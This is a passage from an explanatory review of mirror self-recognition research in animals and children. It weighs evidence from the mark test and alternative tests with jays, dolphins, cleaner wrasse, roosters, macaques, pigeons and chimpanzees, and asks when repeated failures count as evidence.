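In an earlier experiment by the same team, four jays learned to choose the string with food attached when they could see the food directly. This positive control showed that the birds wanted the food and knew how to get it. None of them could choose the right string when the food was visible only in a mirror. However, that was the hardest of the four kinds of task, and Baciadonna and colleagues point out that the jays might have managed an easier one.

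The 2023 study therefore tested how jays respond to a mirror at all. Seven birds could take the same kinds of nuts from in front of a mirror or a wooden panel. Over 16 sessions they took 89 pieces from in front of the wood and 21 from in front of the mirror, as if avoiding the reflection. The researchers then put waxworms, which jays love, in front of the mirror and ordinary cat biscuits in front of the wood. Four of the birds now took about 620 items from the mirror side. They also spent much longer facing the mirror, partly because their food was there. After eating, they flew to a high perch. No bird used the mirror to examine itself in either task.

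A third task tested whether the angle of the mirror mattered. Birds often see reflections in water, so a flat mirror might alarm a jay less than an upright one, where the reflection looks like another bird facing it. Five of eight jays collected 20 worms from a tube at the centre of a flat mirror, but only one did so from an upright mirror. With wooden boards instead, six did so from the flat board and five from the upright one. These results are consistent with upright reflections putting jays off, but the difference was not statistically significant, and every bird was tested with the mirrors before the boards.

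The researchers decided not to give the jays a mark test. Jays that avoid a mirror have little chance to learn what it shows, so we would have learned little about self-recognition from a failure. Food brought the birds to the mirror but did not make them explore it.

### Does using a mirror require self-recognition?

Many species that fail the mark test, including pigs, sea lions and African grey parrots, can use a mirror as a tool. Gallup and others conclude that an animal can use a mirror without recognising itself. Kohda and colleagues think that these species do recognise themselves, and that experimenters have missed it because the animals don't bother to remove the mark.

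Kohda and colleagues argue that an animal has to stop treating its reflection as a rival before it can use a mirror to find food. Several of these species also make repeated movements in front of the mirror, apparently to test whether the reflection moves with them. The researchers suggest that this testing leads the animal to recognise itself, and that only then can it use the mirror as a tool.

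The fact that many mirror users fail the mark test does not refute this, because whether those failures are genuine is the point in dispute. A better objection is that the first three mirror-use tasks do not seem to require self-recognition. An animal could learn that food in the mirror means food behind itself, while treating its own image as a harmless stranger or ignoring it. Success at mirror-guided reaching would help Kohda and colleagues' case more, because the animal has to connect its own movements with those in the mirror. The repeated movements are also ambiguous because, as Murray and colleagues point out, the animal may be trying to get a strangely imitative companion to respond normally.

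Kohda and colleagues discuss marmosets that could use a mirror to retrieve hidden food but did not touch a dot of chocolate cream on their own heads, and tried to eat it off the reflection. They find this puzzling but concede that mirror use may be separable from self-recognition. They also count Eurasian jays among the species that can use a mirror, citing the string-pulling experiment, but Baciadonna and colleagues, who ran that experiment, say that no jay succeeded with the mirror.

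If an animal passes a mirror-use test but fails the mark test, Gallup treats the failure as stronger evidence that the animal does not recognise itself, because the success rules out one other explanation. Kohda and colleagues would take the same success as evidence that the failure was a false negative. The marmoset results support Gallup's view, at least for the simpler tasks.

### Tests that do without a mirror

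Some animals, such as dogs, may fail because the test relies on the wrong sense. In an "olfactory mirror" test published in 2017, Alexandra Horowitz found that dogs spent longer investigating their own odour when it had been modified. The altered odour serves as the mark, since a dog that knows its own smell should notice the change.

Gallup and Anderson discussed the test in a 2018 paper on attempts to show self-recognition outside the primates, and in 2020 they still did not count dogs among the animals that had shown it. A dog might sniff for longer simply because a familiar smell has become unfamiliar. It could notice the change without treating the smell as its own, much as a person might notice a new smell in a neighbour's house. The test also has no close equivalent to touching the mark. A chimpanzee that sees dye on its brow in the mirror reaches for its own brow, while a dog that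 lingers over the sample only shows interest in the sample. The result shows that dogs can detect a change in their own odour, but not that they recognise the odour as their own.

Vanhooland and colleagues also gave the apes that had received the hand mirrors a test without a mirror, based on one for young children. They mounted a box of food on a pole so that an ape had to climb onto the lid to reach it. The ape could lift the lid only after stepping off, so its own body was the obstacle. Chimpanzees succeeded in about 98% of their attempts and gorillas in about 97%. The apes may have learned the solution by watching one another or by feeling the lid press against them. But if the task measures knowledge of one's own body, gorillas have that knowledge even though they do poorly with mirrors.

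### Dolphins, which cannot touch a mark

A dolphin has no hands to touch a mark, so it would fail the standard test even if it recognised itself. Researchers therefore score whether it uses the mirror to look at the mark. Critics of the earlier studies objected that it is hard to tell whether a dolphin turning in front of a mirror is inspecting itself or reacting to what it takes for another dolphin.

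Loth, Güntürkün and colleagues (2022), in *Through the looking glass*, wanted a measure that required less interpretation. They drew rings around the eyes of four dolphins, using yellow dye for one eye and transparent dye that felt the same for the other. In some sessions both rings were transparent. They then timed how long each eye faced the mirror. A dolphin reacting only to being handled would have no reason to favour the yellow side.

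Three of the four dolphins spent longer at the mirror when one ring was yellow. The results for which side they showed were less clear. The three males tended to swim anticlockwise, which turned their right eyes towards the mirror anyway. They showed the left side more when the left ring was yellow, and also showed the right side more when the right ring was yellow, but the increase for the right side was not significant.

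The fourth dolphin, Darwin, made little use of the mirror. But he swam up to the water's surface, which also reflects, and turned his yellow-ringed side towards it more than his other side. If the researchers had filmed only the mirror, they would have counted him as a failure.

A dolphin could also show this preference without recognising itself. If it took the reflection for a stranger with a yellow ring, it could see that ring only by turning its own yellow side to the mirror. Loth and colleagues tested this explanation by checking whether dolphins looked longer at a companion when the companion had a yellow ring. They found no significant difference, but they could make the comparison in only two dolphins. The case for self-recognition therefore rests partly on a null result from a very small sample.

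A study of beluga whales, which also lack hands, faces similar problems. Mildener, Buchman and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for mirror self-recognition in beluga whales (Delphinapterus leucas)*, report that two of four belugas examined themselves at a mirror and that one of the two passed one of her first mark tests. They used a two-way mirror, and Loth and colleagues had found in pilot work that dolphins could see people behind such a mirror. But the beluga study included a transparent panel for comparison, which should help to separate reactions to a reflection from interest in what is behind the glass.

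### Which explanations have turned a failure into a pass?

The best evidence is for the effect of mirror type. Nine chimpanzees that did not explore themselves with a large mirror did with a small one, although by then they had also had more time to learn. Darwin is a different but clear case, having shown the behaviour the researchers were looking for at another reflecting surface. For dolphins in general, scoring inspection makes a pass possible where the standard test rules it out, but it also makes the meaning of a pass less certain.

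The other explanations have not yet led to such a change. Mirror size could plausibly explain why the first elephants failed, and fear of reflections could plausibly explain why jays would fail. Dogs have done well on a different test, but this does not show that they would recognise themselves in a mirror if they were interested in looking. The explanation that gorillas fail because they avoid eye contact has the least support. Neither angled mirrors nor hand mirrors led to convincing self-recognition, and the gorillas in the largest of these studies readily held mirrors up to their eyes.

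## Did the subject care about the mark?

An animal that recognises itself but doesn't mind a dot of paint on its forehead will fail the mark test, and on video it may look just like one that mistook its reflection for another animal.

Most experimenters use dye or stickers that mean nothing to the animal. Joshua Plotnik, who tested the elephants at the Bronx Zoo, doubts that elephants care about such marks. In Scientific American's *Kids (and Animals) Who Fail Classic Mirror Tests*, he points out that primates groom things off their bodies, while elephants put mud and dirt onto theirs. That could be why only one of his three elephants touched its mark.

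A second, visible mark is a useful control only if it is like the hidden one. *Investigating Behavioral Responses to Mirrors and the Mark Test* reports that zebra finches, which are very sensitive to touch, pulled small stickers off the feathers under their beaks within seconds, so the test itself used paint. A finch that removes a sticker it can feel may still ignore a spot of paint it can only see.

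Experimenters can also choose a mark that the animal already has a reason to remove.

### Cleaner wrasse and marks that look like parasites

Cleaner wrasse eat parasites off other fish. Their main prey is a crustacean one or two millimetres long, which looks like a small brown dot. Kohda's team in Osaka reasoned that a brown dot on a wrasse's own throat would look like a parasite, so a wrasse that recognised itself would try to remove it. A fish cannot touch its throat, so the researchers counted how often each wrasse scraped its throat against a rock or the bottom of the tank.

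In the team's first study, *If a fish can pass the mark test, what are the implications* (2019), three of four fish scraped. Kohda and colleagues ran a larger set of experiments in 2022. They usually gave each fish about a week with a mirror that covered one wall of its tank. At night they anaesthetised the fish and injected a dot of coloured plastic under the skin of its throat. The next morning they filmed the fish for two hours with the mirror covered and two hours with it uncovered.

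| Fish | Mark | What the fish could see | Fish that scraped their throats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | None | Mirror | 0 |
| Same 8 | Transparent | Mirror | 0 |
| Same 8 | Brown | Covered mirror | 0 |
| Same 8 | Brown | Mirror | 8 |
| 6 others | Blue | Mirror | 0 |
| Same 6 | Green | Mirror | 0 |
| Same 6 | Brown | Mirror | 6 |

The first eight fish scraped their throats about 2.3 times an hour when they had a brown mark and a mirror, and spent about three times as long as before in the upright posture that shows the throat in the mirror. They scraped other parts of their bodies equally often in every condition, so they had not just become more restless. In their 2025 review, Kohda and colleagues put the total for brown marks at 37 of 38 fish. That count evidently leaves out fish that had never seen a mirror before, which did worse.

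The blue and green marks matched the brown ones in size, material and position. Wrasse can see both colours, yet they adopted the upright posture no more often with these marks than with none. The review reports five fish for each colour, but the original paper describes six fish that each received all three colours in turn.

None of the six fish passed with a blue mark, which is weak evidence by itself because it is compatible with a true pass rate as high as 39%. But the same six fish all scraped at brown marks, and that comparison is much stronger evidence. The brown mark came last, after a few more days with the mirror, but practice is unlikely to explain the difference because other wrasse scraped at brown marks within two hours of first seeing a mirror.

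If the scraping shows self-recognition, all the failures with blue and green marks were false negatives. An experimenter who had used only blue marks would have concluded that the wrasse fails the test. Testing more fish would not have exposed the mistake, since the obstacle was the same for all of them.

We cannot tell from the wrasse results how many other species have failed because they did not care about the mark. Chimpanzees do touch dye that has no meaning for them, although they soon lose interest in it. Kohda and colleagues suggest that only very curious or playful animals will inspect a mark that means nothing to them. They want researchers to retest most species with marks that matter to the animal.

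### Other explanations of the scraping

Critics such as Gallup and Anderson (2020), in *Self-Recognition in Animals*, reject the scraping as evidence of self-recognition. If they are right, the tests with blue and green marks did not miss an ability the fish had. Gallup told National Geographic that the wrasse may take the reflection for another fish with a parasite on its throat, and scrape to draw that fish's attention to it. He says in Hakai Magazine's *Is This Fish Self-Aware?* that wrasse have a "hardwired preoccupation" with such blemishes. His explanation accounts for the effect of colour equally well, since a fish that eats parasites should react to brown dots on others and ignore blue ones.

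The primatologist Frans de Waal (2019), in *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness*, objected that the behaviour was ambiguous and that the injected marks irritated the skin. He thought the wrasse had an intermediate understanding of mirrors, closer to that of monkeys than of apes. According to Sierra Club's *“Self-Aware” Fish Raise Questions About Animal Cognition*, he also suggested that seeing a parasite on another fish might set off scraping, as itching can spread between people.

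Kohda and colleagues designed several of the 2022 experiments to answer these objections. To test for irritation, they injected the brown plastic into six fish at a depth of about 3 mm instead of less than 1 mm. These fish scraped about equally often with and without a mirror, whereas fish with ordinary marks never scraped without one. An ordinary mark therefore does not seem to itch enough to cause scraping by itself. But the fish might still feel it faintly, and that feeling might cause scraping when combined with the sight of what looks like a parasite.

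The researchers put marked fish in neighbouring tanks, separated by clear glass, to test whether seeing a parasite on another fish was enough to make a fish scrape. None of the six fish scraped in two hours. This counts against both the signalling and the contagion explanations, though a neighbour may show its throat less often than a reflection, which turns its throat to the glass whenever the fish does.

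The best evidence against these explanations comes from a later experiment with photographs, which Kohda and colleagues describe in their review. They showed unmarked fish a photograph of a fish with a brown dot painted on its throat. The fish scraped their own throats only if they had experience with a mirror and the photograph was of themselves. They had no mark, so they could not have felt one. They also did not scrape when the photograph showed a stranger with the dot, so seeing an apparent parasite on another fish was not enough to make them scrape.

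The fish in neighbouring tanks did not scrape, though they too had had several days to get used to each other. This counts against a possible defence of Gallup's view, that the wrasse signals only to familiar companions and had come to treat its own image as one.

Results from fish that have never seen a mirror are harder to interpret. Gallup and Anderson expect such animals to fail at first, as Gallup's chimpanzees did. In 2022, Kohda and colleagues marked nine wrasse before showing them a mirror, and five scraped within two hours, though less often than fish with mirror experience. The researchers admitted that this result could count for or against self-recognition.

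Sogawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish*, observed nine cleaner fish more closely. Seven began by attacking the reflection. After a quieter period, all nine made repeated movements while watching the mirror, which the researchers interpret as checking whether the reflection moved with them. Six scraped their throats within two hours of first seeing the mirror, the quickest after about half an hour. They always did so after the last of these repeated movements. Sogawa and colleagues argue that learning by association would take longer, so the fish must have had a sense of self before they saw a mirror.

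Their argument depends on how quickly a wrasse can learn that a reflection moves with it, which nobody has measured independently. A built-in reaction to parasites could also appear without days of learning, but then the fish that saw a marked neighbour or a photograph of a marked stranger should have reacted too. The fish checked before they scraped, which fits self-recognition better.

Three of the fish later picked up pieces of shrimp, dropped them beside the mirror and followed them down while watching the reflection. Sogawa and colleagues think the fish were exploring how mirrors work, which a fish could do without recognising itself.

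Together, the experiments make self-recognition more plausible than any rival explanation proposed so far. However, they all come from Kohda's laboratory. The eight-fish replication used new experimenters, but a replication by an independent group would be more convincing.

### Marmosets that wanted the mark

Experimenters usually cannot tell from a failed mark test whether the animal noticed the mark and wanted it. The marmosets that tried to eat chocolate cream off their reflections clearly did both, so low motivation does not explain their null result.

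As Kohda and colleagues concede, the marmosets probably did not recognise their own faces. An animal that did could easily have got the chocolate. But Kohda and colleagues still criticise the design because nobody had first trained the marmosets to eat spots of cream off parts of their bodies that they could see. A marmoset might not expect to find food on its own fur. A control with cream on the arm would have tested this, and if the marmosets had eaten it, their failure at the mirror would be stronger evidence against self-recognition.

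### Training an animal to respond to marks

When no natural mark works, an experimenter can train the animal to care about an artificial one. Pigeons do not pass the mark test spontaneously. Uchino and Watanabe first rewarded pigeons with food for pecking at a mark in the experimental chamber, then put the same mark on the birds' bodies and rewarded them for pecking at it. After this training, the pigeons pecked at marks on themselves in the mirror test.

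Chang and colleagues trained macaques with an irritating laser whose spot the monkeys could see in a mirror. The macaques then passed the mark test and, without further training, used mirrors to look at parts of their bodies they could not otherwise see. In an earlier study, rhesus macaques with surgical implants on their heads had also inspected themselves in mirrors. The researchers thought the implants were so noticeable that the monkeys looked more closely and came to recognise themselves. De Waal thought the monkeys might have learned only that a sight in the mirror goes with a feeling on the head.

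The same doubt applies to the laser training. It gives the monkey a reason to touch the spot, but it also teaches the monkey where to reach when it sees something in the mirror, so a pass after training doesn't show which of these the monkey lacked before. The spontaneous self-inspection is more informative because nobody trained it. It suggests that macaques can learn to use a mirror to inspect their own bodies, but not that they could already do so when they failed the standard test.

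A cleaner design would teach the animal to remove marks only from places it can see directly. This would give it a reason to remove marks without teaching it anything about mirrors, so a change in its behaviour at the mirror would suggest that a lack of motivation had been the obstacle. The gorilla Mopie's training came close to this, but he was only one animal.

### Roosters and the hawk

Another approach replaces the mark with a situation the animal already responds to. Hillemacher, Ocklenburg and colleagues (2023), in *Roosters do not warn the bird in the mirror*, used alarm calls. A rooster that sees a bird of prey tends to call if another chicken is nearby to warn, but it keeps quiet if it is alone, because calling could draw attention to itself. A rooster should therefore call if it treats its reflection as another chicken, and keep quiet if it knows the reflection is itself.

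The researchers placed each rooster in one half of an arena and projected a hawk's silhouette flying across the ceiling. The hawk appeared three times in each condition, 15 minutes apart, so a rooster could score up to three alarm calls. The other half was empty, hidden by a mirror, or occupied by a visible rooster of the same breed. In a fourth condition, a second rooster stood behind the mirror, to check whether its smell or sounds were enough to cause calling. Of the 68 roosters, 58 took part in the first three conditions, and 28 of those took part in all four.

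| Next to the rooster | Mean alarm calls, 58 roosters | Mean alarm calls, 28 roosters |
|---|---|---|
| Empty compartment | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Mirror | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Mirror with a rooster hidden behind it | not compared | 0.39 |
| Visible rooster | 1.33 | 1.07 |

The roosters called about three times as often beside a visible rooster as beside a mirror, a statistically significant difference. Their calling did not differ significantly between the mirror and the empty compartment. The birds do not react to a reflection as they do to a real companion.

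Eighteen of the roosters also took a mark test, with pink powder on the feathers below the beak. When they had a pink mark and a mirror, they directed about 21% of their self-touches to that area, compared with 16 to 17% in the three control conditions. The difference was far from significant, and no bird passed. Hillemacher and colleagues conclude that a test based on natural behaviour can reveal an ability that the mark test misses.

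The mark test gave weak evidence that roosters cannot recognise themselves. The birds had spent at most a few hours with a mirror, and the researchers did not include a mark that the birds could see directly, so we don't know whether pink powder interests a rooster.

The alarm-call test, by contrast, counts silence as a sign of self-recognition, so a bird could appear to pass by ignoring the mirror. Although the trials with a visible companion were a good positive control for calling, showing that the roosters noticed the hawk and would warn another bird, they did not show that the roosters would notice a bird in a mirror.

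Hillemacher and colleagues raise another explanation, which they could not rule out. The rooster may see the reflection as a strange bird that copies its every movement, and not as a companion worth warning. They add that the rooster must react quickly to a hawk, which leaves little time to respond to an odd stranger.

A rooster might also have kept quiet because it took its reflection for a rival. Roosters tend to warn hens and related males, but stay silent near an unrelated rival. The visible roosters were of the same breed, and many were probably familiar to the bird being tested, since the researchers kept each breed or flock together. Its reflection would look like a male it had never met.

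The roosters' behaviour before the test does not help decide between these explanations. They turned their heads more when a mirror was present, but unlike chimpanzees, they did not move from responding socially to the reflection to examining themselves. The alarm-call test shows that roosters distinguish a reflection from a real bird. To show that they recognise themselves, it would need a control in which they did not warn their own reflection but did warn an equally unfamiliar bird, preferably one seen in a mirror.

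### Children who pass late or not at all

When a child fails the mark test, researchers can check for a sense of self in other ways, which they can't do with a rooster. An older child can give her name and talk about what she did yesterday.

Western children begin to touch the mark between 18 and 24 months. *Cultural Variations in Children's Mirror Self-Recognition* (Broesch, Callaghan and colleagues, 2011) reports that only two of 82 Kenyan children between 18 months and six years old passed a simplified mark test. It also reports low pass rates in several other non-Western places, including Fiji, in contrast to the usual results from the United States and Canada.

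According to Scientific American, most of the Kenyan children froze in front of the mirror, looked very uncomfortable, and did not smile at the reflection or greet it. Broesch interprets this as indirect evidence that they recognized themselves. Robert Mitchell, a psychologist, suggests that children raised in cultures that value fitting in are not supposed to look different from others, so the sight of the mark stuns them.

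However, a child might also freeze because a stranger is filming her, or because she mistakes her reflection for a child she doesn't know. If the mark causes the freezing, children should freeze less in front of a mirror when they have no mark. Comparing the two conditions would give better evidence than the freezing alone.

Whatever the freezing means, it is very unlikely that 80 of the 82 children lacked a sense of self, since the oldest were six. If all 82 had one, then about 98% of children with a sense of self in this community fail the test, so another child's failure would be almost no evidence that she lacks one. Conclusions about self-recognition need more care, because a child can have a clear idea of who she is and still not understand that the figure in the mirror is her.

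Unfamiliarity with mirrors could cause that kind of failure. Many Western parents hold their children up to a mirror and ask, "Who's that?" Children with few mirrors at home miss this practice. But Sogawa and colleagues cite studies in which toddlers and a group of adults in Papua New Guinea, none of whom had used a mirror before, recognised themselves within minutes. Lack of practice may delay recognition by a few minutes, but it seems unlikely to explain nearly all the failures at age six.

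*Social awareness and early self-recognition* (2012) describes an experiment on social norms with 86 children aged 14 to 52 months. In one condition, only the child had a mark. In the other, the experimenter and the parent wore one too, so that the mark looked normal. Children passed in both conditions, so seeing the mark on adults does not stop every child from reaching for her own. The experiment does not recreate the situation Mitchell describes, in which a child is alarmed to be the only one who looks different.

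Differences in upbringing may matter more at younger ages. Heidi Keller and colleagues found that Costa Rican toddlers were more likely to recognise themselves at 18 to 20 months than Nso toddlers in Cameroon. In 2012, Kärtner, Keller and colleagues reported that toddlers aged 16 to 21 months passed more often in cities in Germany and India than in villages in India and Cameroon. Because the difference also appeared within India, it seems to depend on how families live and not only on nationality.

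Keller argued that children whose families emphasise interdependence over independence pass later, whereas Broesch thinks that for many Kenyan children the test does not measure self-recognition at all. Cebioğlu and Broesch therefore asked whether early social experience accounts for the differences between 18 and 24 months in *Explaining cross-cultural variation in mirror self-recognition* (2021).

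The two explanations can both be right for different ages. At 18 months, many children in any country do not yet recognise themselves, so some of the failures in Cameroon may reflect a real difference in timing. At six, children almost certainly have a sense of self, so reluctance to touch the mark is a much more likely explanation. Researchers could test this explanation by teaching the children to wipe a similar mark off a doll, without a mirror, and then repeating the mirror test.

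## When is repeated failure good evidence that an animal lacks self-recognition?

Gordon Gallup and James Anderson argued that monkeys fail mirror tests because they cannot recognise themselves. In their view, only humans and great apes have convincingly shown that they can. Their case rests on decades of studies in which monkeys kept failing as researchers removed one possible obstacle after another.

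### Decades of failures in monkeys

In 1970 Gallup gave macaques and chimpanzees the same kind of test. The chimpanzees passed, so the test could detect self-recognition in at least one related species. *Which Primates Recognize Themselves in Mirrors?* (Anderson and Gallup, 2011) lists later attempts to make the test easier for monkeys, including angled mirrors, portable mirrors and more noticeable marks. Some monkeys had mirrors from birth, and others had them for years. In their 2015 review, Anderson and Gallup conclude that none of this produced convincing, repeatable self-recognition in any monkey.

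Variety in the procedures matters more than the number of failures. Ten failures under one procedure may all have the same cause, unrelated to self-recognition. Explaining failures across many different procedures this way requires an obstacle common to all of them. Indifference to dye is an unlikely one, because rhesus monkeys readily investigate marks on parts of their bodies that they can see directly.

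The one early claim of success came in 1995, when Hauser and colleagues dyed the white crests of cotton-top tamarins and reported 13 touches to the dyed hair by five animals. The same laboratory failed to repeat the result in 2001.

Some macaques have also behaved as if the reflection were another monkey, which is stronger evidence against self-recognition than ignoring a mark. In one study, rhesus monkeys with years of mirror experience had mostly lost interest in their reflections. When the experimenters moved the mirror to the other side of the cage, the monkeys briefly went back to treating the reflection as another monkey. Five years later, the experimenters turned the mirror away from two monkeys for several days. When they turned it back, both became aggressive, as if seeing strangers. By contrast, when researchers retested 12 chimpanzees after eight years, 67% reacted as they had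 before.

In 1985 Menzel and colleagues tested whether chimpanzees and rhesus monkeys could reach for hidden food while watching their own hand in a mirror. The chimpanzees did so easily, but the monkeys failed and threatened the reflected hand as it came near the food. A lack of interest in dye cannot explain the monkeys' behavior, because the task was to reach for food.

### Macaques with head implants

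*Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta) Do Recognize Themselves in the Mirror* (Rajala, Reininger and colleagues, 2010) presented the first serious challenge. Two macaques in a brain-recording laboratory, with acrylic blocks fixed to their skulls, held up small mirrors while grooming around the blocks, although both failed the mark test.

The researchers then filmed five males with implants for five hours with a small mirror and five hours with a large one, and for just as long with each mirror covered in black plastic. All five used a mirror to look at parts of their bodies they could not see directly, including their genitals. They touched these parts while looking at the small mirror about 3.7 times an hour when it was uncovered, compared with 0.4 times when it was covered.

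Anderson and Gallup objected that the monkeys could feel the blocks and might have touched them without a mirror. They also objected that the study gave no figures for touches made while a monkey was looking elsewhere. This second criticism is fair because the study scored touches made while looking at the mirror. Monkeys look less at black plastic, so the count would have fallen even if total touching had stayed the same. But this probably explains only part of the difference, because when the small mirror was covered, the monkeys looked at it about 29% as often as when it was uncovered but made only about 11% as many touches while looking at it.

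The feel of an implant also cannot explain why the monkeys inspected their genitals. One monkey began inspecting his after the researchers temporarily removed his implant. However, the researchers left out a sixth monkey that had an implant but ignored the mirror. The people scoring the videos also knew the hypothesis. When the researchers introduced the large mirror, the monkeys looked behind it and at first made some social responses to the reflection, although they had lived with small mirrors for most of their lives.

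Anderson and Gallup proposed removing the implants, letting the wounds heal and then giving the monkeys an ordinary mark test. Failing that test would not settle whether the monkeys can recognize themselves, because Rajala and colleagues expect monkeys to respond only to a change as noticeable as the implant. A better test would use a mark that is as striking as the implant but that the monkey cannot feel.

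### Macaques that passed after training

In *Mirror-Induced Self-Directed Behaviors in Rhesus Monkeys after Visual-Somatosensory Training* (2015), Chang and colleagues from Neng Gong's team in Shanghai sat seven macaques in front of a mirror and gave them food for touching the spot where an irritating laser hit their faces. After two to five weeks, the monkeys also touched harmless light spots and odourless dye that they saw in the mirror. In their home cages, five of the seven used mirrors to explore parts of their bodies they could not normally see. None of the four untrained monkeys that were used to mirrors did this. If training made no difference, there would be about a 5% chance that all five monkeys that explored themselves were in the trained group.

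Anderson and Gallup called the result a "trained simulation" of self-recognition. They compared it to teaching someone the answers to an intelligence test, which raises the person's score without making them more intelligent. The monkeys had completed thousands of trials, and they touched laser spots on the cage wall just as they touched spots on their own bodies. Anderson and Gallup inferred that the monkeys were treating their bodies as another surface where touching a spot might earn food.

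Engelking's *Monkeys Learn to Recognize Themselves in a Mirror* describes a control in which researchers put trained monkeys in a cage with a marked, untrained one. The trained monkeys rubbed and licked their companion's mark but did not touch their own faces. This counts against the simplest version of the objection, that they had just learned to touch their faces whenever they saw a marked monkey.

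In their second study, *Monkeys Spontaneously Show Mirror Self-Recognition after Learning Precise Instrumental Mirror Use* (Institute of Neuroscience, Chinese Academy of Sciences, 2017), Chang and colleagues taught three monkeys to touch a light spot on a nearby board that they could see only in a mirror. When the researchers then shone the spot on the monkeys' faces, all three touched it, though they had not been trained to touch their faces. All three also passed a standard mark test and later used mirrors to explore themselves.

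*Spontaneous expression of mirror self-recognition in monkeys* (Liu, Liu and Huang, 2017) describes a further test in which a trained and an untrained monkey shared a cage with a divider that could be glass or a mirror. The monkeys behaved socially towards each other through the glass. When the divider was a mirror, the trained monkeys inspected their own bodies more than the untrained ones did.

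### Did training remove an obstacle or teach the response?

The argument that the macaques had the capacity all along runs as follows:

1. Macaques without the training do not use a mirror to inspect themselves.
2. After training, they do so without any reward for it.
3. If the training had taught them only to touch marks, they would not inspect unmarked parts of their bodies.
4. So the training gave them something more general than a response to marks.
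5. So they could already recognise themselves, and the training removed an obstacle.

Rajala and colleagues would dispute the first step, but their monkeys had implants, and the team did not see monkeys without implants using the mirrors. Anderson and Gallup dispute the second. They describe the behaviour in Chang's videos as simple and stereotyped, such as pulling the face or hair, and deny that it resembles the careful inspection seen in chimpanzees. In *Wild recognition*, Ahmad, Reiderman and colleagues (2025) reply that the trained macaques used the mirror to groom under their chins and look at their genitals, which they say the training cannot explain. In Popular Science's *The test used to see if animals are self-aware*, Annika Paukner, who has also studied monkeys with mirrors, doubts that genital inspection shows self-awareness but agrees that the trained monkeys went beyond what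 they were taught.

The trained pigeons help with the third step. In 1981 Robert Epstein, Robert Lanza and B. F. Skinner wanted to show that an animal could pass the mark test without a self-concept. Nautilus' *When Does a Consciousness Test Not Test for Consciousness?* (2014) describes how they rewarded three pigeons for pecking at blue dots they could see on their own bodies, and separately taught them to use a mirror to find dots on the wall behind them. They then put a dot on each bird's breast and fitted a bib so that the bird could see the dot only in the mirror. The pigeons pecked at the part of the bib covering the dot.

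Several teams failed to replicate the pigeon result reported by sceptics of mirror tests, and some people suspected wishful thinking, until Uchino and Watanabe succeeded in 2014. The earlier failures were therefore probably false negatives about what pigeons can learn.

The pigeons had never earned food for pecking at a dot hidden under a bib. They combined two skills they had learned separately. An animal can therefore pass the mark test in a new situation by combining trained skills. The macaques that moved from a spot on a board to a spot on the face may have done the same, so that transfer is weak evidence of self-recognition. Untrained self-inspection is better evidence, and nobody has reported it in the pigeons.

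But even if the macaques' self-inspection is real, the fifth step does not follow, because the training may have created the ability. Gong told Live Science, in *Can Monkeys Learn to Recognize Themselves in the Mirror?*, that the monkey brain has the "hardware" for self-recognition but needs "software" from training. On that account, an untrained monkey does not yet have the ability, much as an untaught child cannot read.

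The Institute of Neuroscience suggests that monkeys fail because they cannot connect what they see in the mirror with where they feel their bodies to be, not because they lack body awareness. Making this connection seems to be a large part of mirror self-recognition. If so, the untrained monkeys' failures were good evidence that they lacked mirror self-recognition, but poor evidence that they lacked a self-model.

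Chimpanzees also have to learn how mirrors work, but they do so in days and without food rewards. A much smaller study, of one Japanese macaque, suggests that macaques may not need rewards for touching themselves either. In *Neural Evidence of Mirror Self-Recognition in the Secondary Somatosensory Cortex of Macaque*, an experimenter spent two weeks touching the macaque and moving her limbs in front of a mirror. The macaque then touched laser spots that she could see only in the mirror and groomed hidden parts of her body. The experimenters gave her some food to keep her calm, but never for touching herself.

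Anderson and Gallup suggest two further tests of Chang's monkeys. Researchers could take the mirror away for a while and see whether the monkeys treat their reflections as strangers when it returns. They could also give the monkeys Menzel's reaching task. If trained monkeys stayed calm when the mirror returned and solved the reaching task much faster than untrained ones, it would be hard to argue that they had learned only to touch spots.

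### Doubts about the passes

The macaques' failures are informative partly because chimpanzees pass the same test. If the chimpanzees' passes are artefacts, the test may not be able to detect self-recognition in any animal, in which case failing it would not be evidence that an animal lacks self-recognition.

Heyes argued in 1995 that chimpanzees' passes on the mark test might be artefacts of the anaesthetic used when marking them. Experimenters usually watched the chimpanzees first without a mirror and then with one. If a chimpanzee was still groggy during the first period, it would touch its face less than usual, and the return to normal would look like a response to the mirror. On this account, monkeys might fail because they normally touch their faces less often. One study counted 0.3 face touches per five minutes in monkeys and 6.1 in chimpanzees, although another counted 4.2 in different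 monkeys.

Heyes also showed that the effect was often small. Thirty chimpanzees tested by Povinelli and colleagues touched their marks an average of 2.5 times without a mirror and 3.9 times with one, and individuals varied widely. Eleven chimpanzees in a study by Swartz and Evans touched their marks slightly less often with a mirror (2.9 times) than without one (3.3 times).

Gallup and colleagues replied that the experimenters had waited until the animals seemed fully recovered from the anaesthetic, and that most touches came soon after the mirror returned. They added that chimpanzees without mirror experience had the same anaesthetic but did not pass. They also described a chimpanzee, Megan, who touched her marked eyebrow and ear more than the unmarked ones. Heyes answered that Megan might have had an itch or a habit. She wrote that the right test would compare touches to marked and unmarked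 areas, with and without a mirror. A chimpanzee that uses the mirror should touch the marked areas more than the unmarked ones only when the mirror is there.

The anaesthetic cannot explain all the evidence for chimpanzees. The animals in the German and Dutch zoos explored themselves in hand mirrors without being drugged or marked, and Anderson and Gallup cite a 1997 study as further confirmation. Heyes would still ask how an observer can tell that the mirror is guiding an animal's hand. But many laboratories have reported self-recognition in chimpanzees, and the increase in touches that Gallup originally found was large, so it is reasonable to assume that the test can detect self-recognition.

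The evidence for self-recognition in other species is weaker. In 2015 Anderson and Gallup noted that nobody had replicated the passes by one elephant, one dolphin and two magpies, and that the elephant had failed a retest. They also cited work with other members of the crow family suggesting that the magpies had felt their marks. In 2020 Soler and colleagues repeated the magpie experiment and found no evidence of self-recognition.

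A failed replication is itself a null result, so its weight as evidence depends on how often we should expect the original result to recur. If 40% of magpies pass, as in the original study, the chance that eight birds all fail is less than 2%. But if the original birds passed because they felt their marks, we should expect few or no passes once an experimenter removes that cue.

### Can any number of failures count against the hypothesis?

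Sceptics complain that defenders of self-recognition can always find an excuse for a failure, which would make their hypothesis untestable. The complaint is fair when the excuse leads to no new prediction. For example, if a monkey ignores a dye mark, a defender can say that the mark was not noticeable enough, and can say the same again if the monkey ignores a brighter one.

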